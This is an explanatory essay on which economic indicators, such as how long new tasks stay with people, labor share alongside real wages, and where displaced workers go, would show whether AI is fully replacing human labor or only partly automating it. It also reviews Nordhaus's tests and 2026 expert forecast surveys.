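By Bayes' rule, a sign multiplies the odds of near-total replacement by the ratio of its probability under that outcome to its probability under partial automation. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose layoffs in exposed jobs have a probability of 0.8 under near-total replacement and 0.6 under partial automation. Seeing them would raise the odds of near-total replacement by a third. If the probabilities of machines taking over most new tasks within a year were 0.7 and 0.1, seeing that would multiply the odds by seven.

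| Probability of near-total replacement beforehand | After seeing layoffs | After seeing machines take most new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 44% |
| 50% | 57% | 88% |

Layoffs, slower hiring and falling pay in the same occupations usually share a cause, so seeing all three is only slightly stronger evidence of near-total replacement than seeing one. If three signs as weak as layoffs were independent, together they would multiply the odds of near-total replacement by about 2.4.

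The absence of a sign is also evidence. In this example, finding no layoffs in exposed jobs would halve the odds of near-total replacement (0.2 ÷ 0.4), which makes it more informative than finding layoffs.

### Nordhaus's tests

The best-known tests of this kind concern a related question, whether economic growth is about to take off. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for signs of a point after which improvements in computing and AI would make growth rise rapidly. The model assumes that machines can replace labor fairly easily (an elasticity of substitution above one). As machines improve, their owners receive a growing share of income, and output grows faster and is used to buy more machines. With an elasticity of 1.25 and machines that improve by 10% a year, growth in the model takes off after about 70 years.

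| What should happen before a takeoff | What the US data showed |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It slowed slightly |
| Capital's share of income rises toward 100% | It rose by about half a point a year after 2000 |
| Information technology becomes most of the capital stock | Its share rose, but slowly |
| Capital grows much faster than output | It grew slightly more slowly |
| Capital goods get cheaper relative to wages at a faster rate | The decline slowed |
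| Wage growth speeds up | It slowed after 2000 |

*Nordhaus's tests, with data that end between 2012 and 2014.*

Nordhaus concluded that a takeoff was not near. Only the two tests based on shares pointed toward one. In the model, growth passes 20% a year once capital receives about 80% of income. If the trend since 2000 continued, capital would not reach that share until about 2100.

That date depends on the trend continuing at the same pace, which advanced AI might change. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, labor's share of income falls from 60% to 45% by 2030. That is nearly four points a year, about eight times as fast as the trend Nordhaus extrapolated. The tests are better for confirming that a takeoff has begun than for predicting one.

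Fast growth could happen without near-total replacement. In Nordhaus's simulation, capital eventually receives almost all income, yet wages grow explosively. Machines are an imperfect substitute for labor in that simulation, so each worker becomes more productive as machines multiply. In Restrepo's model, where machines can do everything, wages stop rising unless technology improves. Wages would therefore help to tell these economies apart, whereas a boom in output would not.

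#### The 2026 update

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) keeps three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income, and information technology's share of capital. It drops the ratio of capital to output because the theory is ambiguous about which way the ratio would move. The ratio could rise at first, since firms might build many machines before output rises much, and then fall as each machine produces more. It also adds measures such as interest rates and electricity generation, for a total of 12.

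In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated six of the 12 measures in its tracker as neutral, four as mild evidence of a transformation and two as strong evidence. It saw no decisive evidence overall. Only the rating for real interest rates had changed since the lab launched the tracker in June, moving from neutral to mild.

The two strong ratings are for capital's share of income and for the share of software and research in business capital. Both series are continuing old upward trends. The lab deliberately compares recent values with the 2010 level because the theory predicts a lasting rise. This means the continuation of an earlier trend counts as evidence, so both series might have received the same rating even if nobody had invented generative AI.

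Chance could also produce some of the ratings. A series counts as at least mild evidence when it reaches the 80th percentile of its simulated range. Twelve independent series with no trend would therefore produce an average of 2.4 such ratings.

One of the new measures comes close to tracking replacement itself. The lab estimates how much of each dollar spent on a product ultimately goes to owners of capital across the whole supply chain. Suppose a factory without staff sells a device for $100, with $60 going to its owners and $40 to a supplier. If the supplier's workers get $20 and its owners get the other $20, capital's share is 80%. If that share reached 100%, machines would be making the product and everything needed to make it. So far the figure for electronics is flat or falling slightly, and the highest figure for any industry is below its peak from earlier this century.

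Interest rates and investment could give earlier warning because they depend on expectations. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so lenders can demand higher rates. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes a model in which AI companies' investment implies that average growth could rise from 2% to 7%. But investors can be wrong, government borrowing also raises interest rates, and both measures reflect expected growth more than the need for workers.

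### Signs that would separate the outcomes

A useful sign is one that partial automation would rarely produce. Six candidates meet that standard to different degrees:

| Sign | Under partial automation | Under near-total replacement | Risk of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long new tasks stay with people | Many years | Months, or machines do them from the start | High if the sample is mostly computer work |
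| Displaced workers' next jobs | Many find similar pay in less exposed occupations | Pay falls in those occupations too | High in a recession |
| Labor share and real wages | The share may fall while wages rise | Both eventually fall and stay down | Moderate: inflation or market power can have the same effect |
| Cost of AI for whole jobs | Above a worker's pay in many jobs | Below it in almost all | High if sellers lose money or buyers ignore checking |
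| Spread across unrelated occupations | Stalls at some kinds of work | Reaches most, including physical work | Moderate: pilot projects can look like adoption |
| Research done without people | Levels off, or stays within a few fields | Approaches 100% in most fields | High if the measure is code written |

#### New tasks

The time before machines take over a new task is probably the best of the six signs, because people's advantage in new tasks restored demand for labor in the past. Researchers could measure it within a few years by listing 100 tasks that first appear in job advertisements this year, then checking annually which ones still need people. After four years, about 87 of the tasks would still need people if machines take over half every 20 years, compared with 25 if they take over half every two years.

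A sample of new tasks would need to include some from hospitals and building sites, because many of the newest tasks, such as writing prompts, exist because of AI and are unusually well suited to it. People may lose those tasks quickly even if they keep most other new work.

No regular series of this kind seems to exist. The Anthropic Economic Index records what people use Claude for and whether they delegate a task completely or work on it with the model. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) combines these data with payroll records to compare occupations. Neither source records when new tasks appear, and the index covers only one company's models.

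#### Where displaced workers go

Lower pay after losing a job is, by itself, weak evidence of near-total replacement. Many telephone operators took worse-paid work after dial exchanges arrived, even though that was partial automation. People who entered the workforce later did much better, so it makes sense to track new workers as well as those who lose jobs.

Pay in the occupations that displaced workers move into would be more informative. If office workers retrain as electricians and electricians' pay holds up, the economy still needs more human work of that kind. If electricians' pay falls for years while the economy is growing, either too many people have entered the trade at once or machines have begun to do that work too. Fast growth in output per electrician, or firms buying robots to do electricians' work, would suggest that machines are the cause.

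The data for telling the two outcomes apart are incomplete. Every two years the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks displaced workers about their new jobs and pay, but not whether AI took over their old jobs. Stanford's payroll dashboard is updated monthly, but it follows a fixed set of 25,000 firms, so it leaves out new firms and doesn't show where workers go when they leave. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, suggest watching job openings in exposed industries for signs that new work is offsetting displacement. Openings show that firms want workers, but not whether displaced workers get the jobs or what the jobs pay.

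#### The labor share and real wages

Labor's share of income and real wages are much more useful as signs when read together. A falling share with rising wages fits most of recent American history. If both fell for several years during an economic expansion, ordinary partial automation would be a poor explanation. But this sign would come late, because wages could keep rising until machines could do most tasks.

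Temporary falls in real wages are common. Inflation reduced American real wages in 2021 and 2022, before AI could have had much effect. Averages can also be distorted by changes in who is working. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points out that tighter immigration policy raised average output per worker by removing many workers from less productive industries such as farming and construction. Suppose 90 workers each produce $100,000 a year and 10 produce $50,000. If five of the second group leave, average output rises by 2.5% although nobody has become more productive. Average pay can rise in the same way, so it is better to follow the same people's pay over time.

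Governments already publish both series, and Stanford tracks capital's share of income. A measure of the income that goes to AI would be more specific. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues propose one in *Is Software Eating the World?* (2026), but they warn that national accounts mismeasure it, partly because so many firms use AI through the cloud instead of owning it.

#### The cost of a whole job

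No official series compares the cost of using AI for a whole job with the cost of employing a worker to do it. Soto and colleagues at the Federal Reserve decided against publishing a series even for the price firms pay to use AI. Large customers negotiate private contracts, and a model that costs more per unit of text may need less text to finish a task. The cost of integrating AI into a firm's systems is even harder to observe.

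Input costs, such as export prices for Korean memory chips, help show whether compute is getting cheaper. Korean prices are useful here because two Korean companies supply about 70% of the world's main type of computer memory. However, these prices don't measure how much human checking a finished piece of work needs.

A better measure would be the price of finished work with a guarantee. If a company sells tax returns prepared by AI and pays for any mistakes, its price has to cover checking, corrections and failures. Prices well below what human accountants charge would be strong evidence for near-total replacement in that job, provided the company was not losing money to win customers. Similarly low prices in nursing, plumbing and management would be evidence for near-total replacement across nearly all work.

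#### Unrelated occupations

If AI spreads from programming to accounting, the reason could be that both fields have many written examples and answers that are easy to check. If it also took over plumbing, childcare and negotiation within a few years, there would be much less reason to expect a barrier specific to one kind of work to stop it.

In Stanford's adoption data, firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia reported how they use AI now and how they expect to use it in three years. The gap between current and expected use was relatively large for robotics and autonomous vehicles. If use is still well below those expectations in 2029, physical work will have proved harder to automate than firms thought. If use rises as expected, we will also need to look at how many people still do the work, because a firm can buy robots and still need most of its staff.

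Soto and colleagues suggest another measure, the gap in productivity growth between industries that are more and less exposed to AI. A wider gap would suggest that AI is having an effect, but it would fit partial automation at least as well as near-total replacement. If robots then automated the less exposed industries too, the gap could narrow, so a narrow gap could mean either that AI had done little or that it had spread almost everywhere.

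#### Research without people

The share of research done without people would be a leading sign, because automated research could speed up progress on the other five signs. It is also the sign with the least data, and AI companies hold most of the relevant records. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a 2026 Anthropic Institute publication on measuring the pace of AI development inside leading laboratories, but there is no standard public series on the share itself.

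The amount of code that AI writes is a poor way to tell partial automation from near-total replacement. If AI does 90% of the work on a research project and people do the other 10% one step at a time, the research can become at most ten times as fast, and it still stops when they stop working. The number of human hours behind each useful result would be more informative, especially if outside experts judged the results.

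Even fully automated AI research would be only indirect evidence about other work, because software experiments run on computers, while developing a new drug requires laboratory work and patients. Similar automation in biology, engineering and robotics as well would be much harder to explain if automation were going to remain partial.

### What economists and AI experts forecast

People who expect very capable AI still disagree about how many of these signs would follow. From October 2025 to February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organizations, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026).

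Respondents considered three levels that AI might reach by 2030. At the "rapid" level, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, reduces years of research to months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. A capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today. This level is close to near-total replacement, but it covers most tasks rather than almost all of them. On average, economists gave it a 14% probability, compared with 47% for moderate progress and 39% for slow progress.

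| Median forecast for around 2050 | Economists, overall | Economists, if progress is rapid | AI experts, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 58% | 55% | 54% |
| Unemployment | 5% | 6% | 8% |
| Labor share | 50% | 45% | 40% |

About 62% of American adults now work or are looking for work. Karger and colleagues compare the rapid forecast with the slow one and attribute a little over half of the decline that economists expect in this share, or about 10 million workers, to AI. Most of the rest comes from an aging population.

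These effects are mild for machines that outperform people at most tasks. The most common reason economists gave was that new technologies take decades to spread, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. That is a good argument about the years just after 2030, but a weaker one about 2050, because adoption could be complete by then and because those earlier technologies left most tasks to people.

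The medians also don't show how uncertain the economists were. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts for rapid progress and found about a 14% chance that fewer than 45% of adults would be working or looking for work in 2050. The economists also gave rapid progress itself a 14% chance, so the probability of rapid progress followed by participation that low is about 2%.

#### Do they disagree about AI or about economics?

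Tom Cunningham of METR has argued that forecasts differ mainly because people disagree about how capable AI will become. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that growth forecasts vary so much largely because AI researchers expect AGI and most economists don't.

Karger and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They broke down the variation in economists' forecasts of the share of adults in the workforce in 2050. Disagreement about what a given level of AI would do accounted for about 40% of the variation, while disagreement about which level AI would reach accounted for 0.2%. Most of the rest was each economist's own uncertainty.

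An example shows how the second figure can be so small. Suppose two forecasters put the probability of rapid progress at 10% and 30%, and both expect such progress to add one percentage point to growth. Their overall growth forecasts differ by only 0.2 points. If both instead put the probability at 20%, but one expects rapid progress to add one point and the other expects six, their forecasts differ by one point.

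The result therefore depends on who takes part in the survey. If both forecasters thought rapid progress would add 28 points to growth, as in some predictions of explosive growth, probabilities of 10% and 30% would put their forecasts 5.6 points apart. The survey included few people with such views. Only about 3% of the experts invited completed it, and they saw historical data as they answered, which may have pulled their forecasts toward the past. The rapid level also has no upper limit, so two economists could agree on its probability while imagining very different machines, and the calculation would count that as a disagreement about economics.

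Still, a later survey supports the finding. In February 2026, a separate panel thought rapid progress was more likely, but its economic forecasts differed little.

How a survey asks about AI also seems to affect the answers. In Karger and colleagues' survey, the public's median forecast for growth up to 2030 was 2.4% a year, about the same as now. Korinek and colleagues instead asked 10,980 American adults what AI would be able to do, how widely people would use it and how much it would save. Using the median answers, their model projected that GDP in 2030 would be about 8% higher than without AI, which implies more than a percentage point of extra growth a year. People may expect large changes from AI without factoring them in when asked to forecast growth directly.

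Economists and AI experts also disagree about where people would work, and data on displaced workers could help settle this. Care and service jobs now make up about 46% of the US labor force. If AI progress is rapid, economists expect that share to reach 57% by 2050, while AI experts expect only 50%. The economists' forecast implies that these jobs would absorb many of the people who lose other work. Steady pay in these jobs would show that customers still wanted more human work, while growing employment at falling pay would look more like what happened to the handloom weavers.
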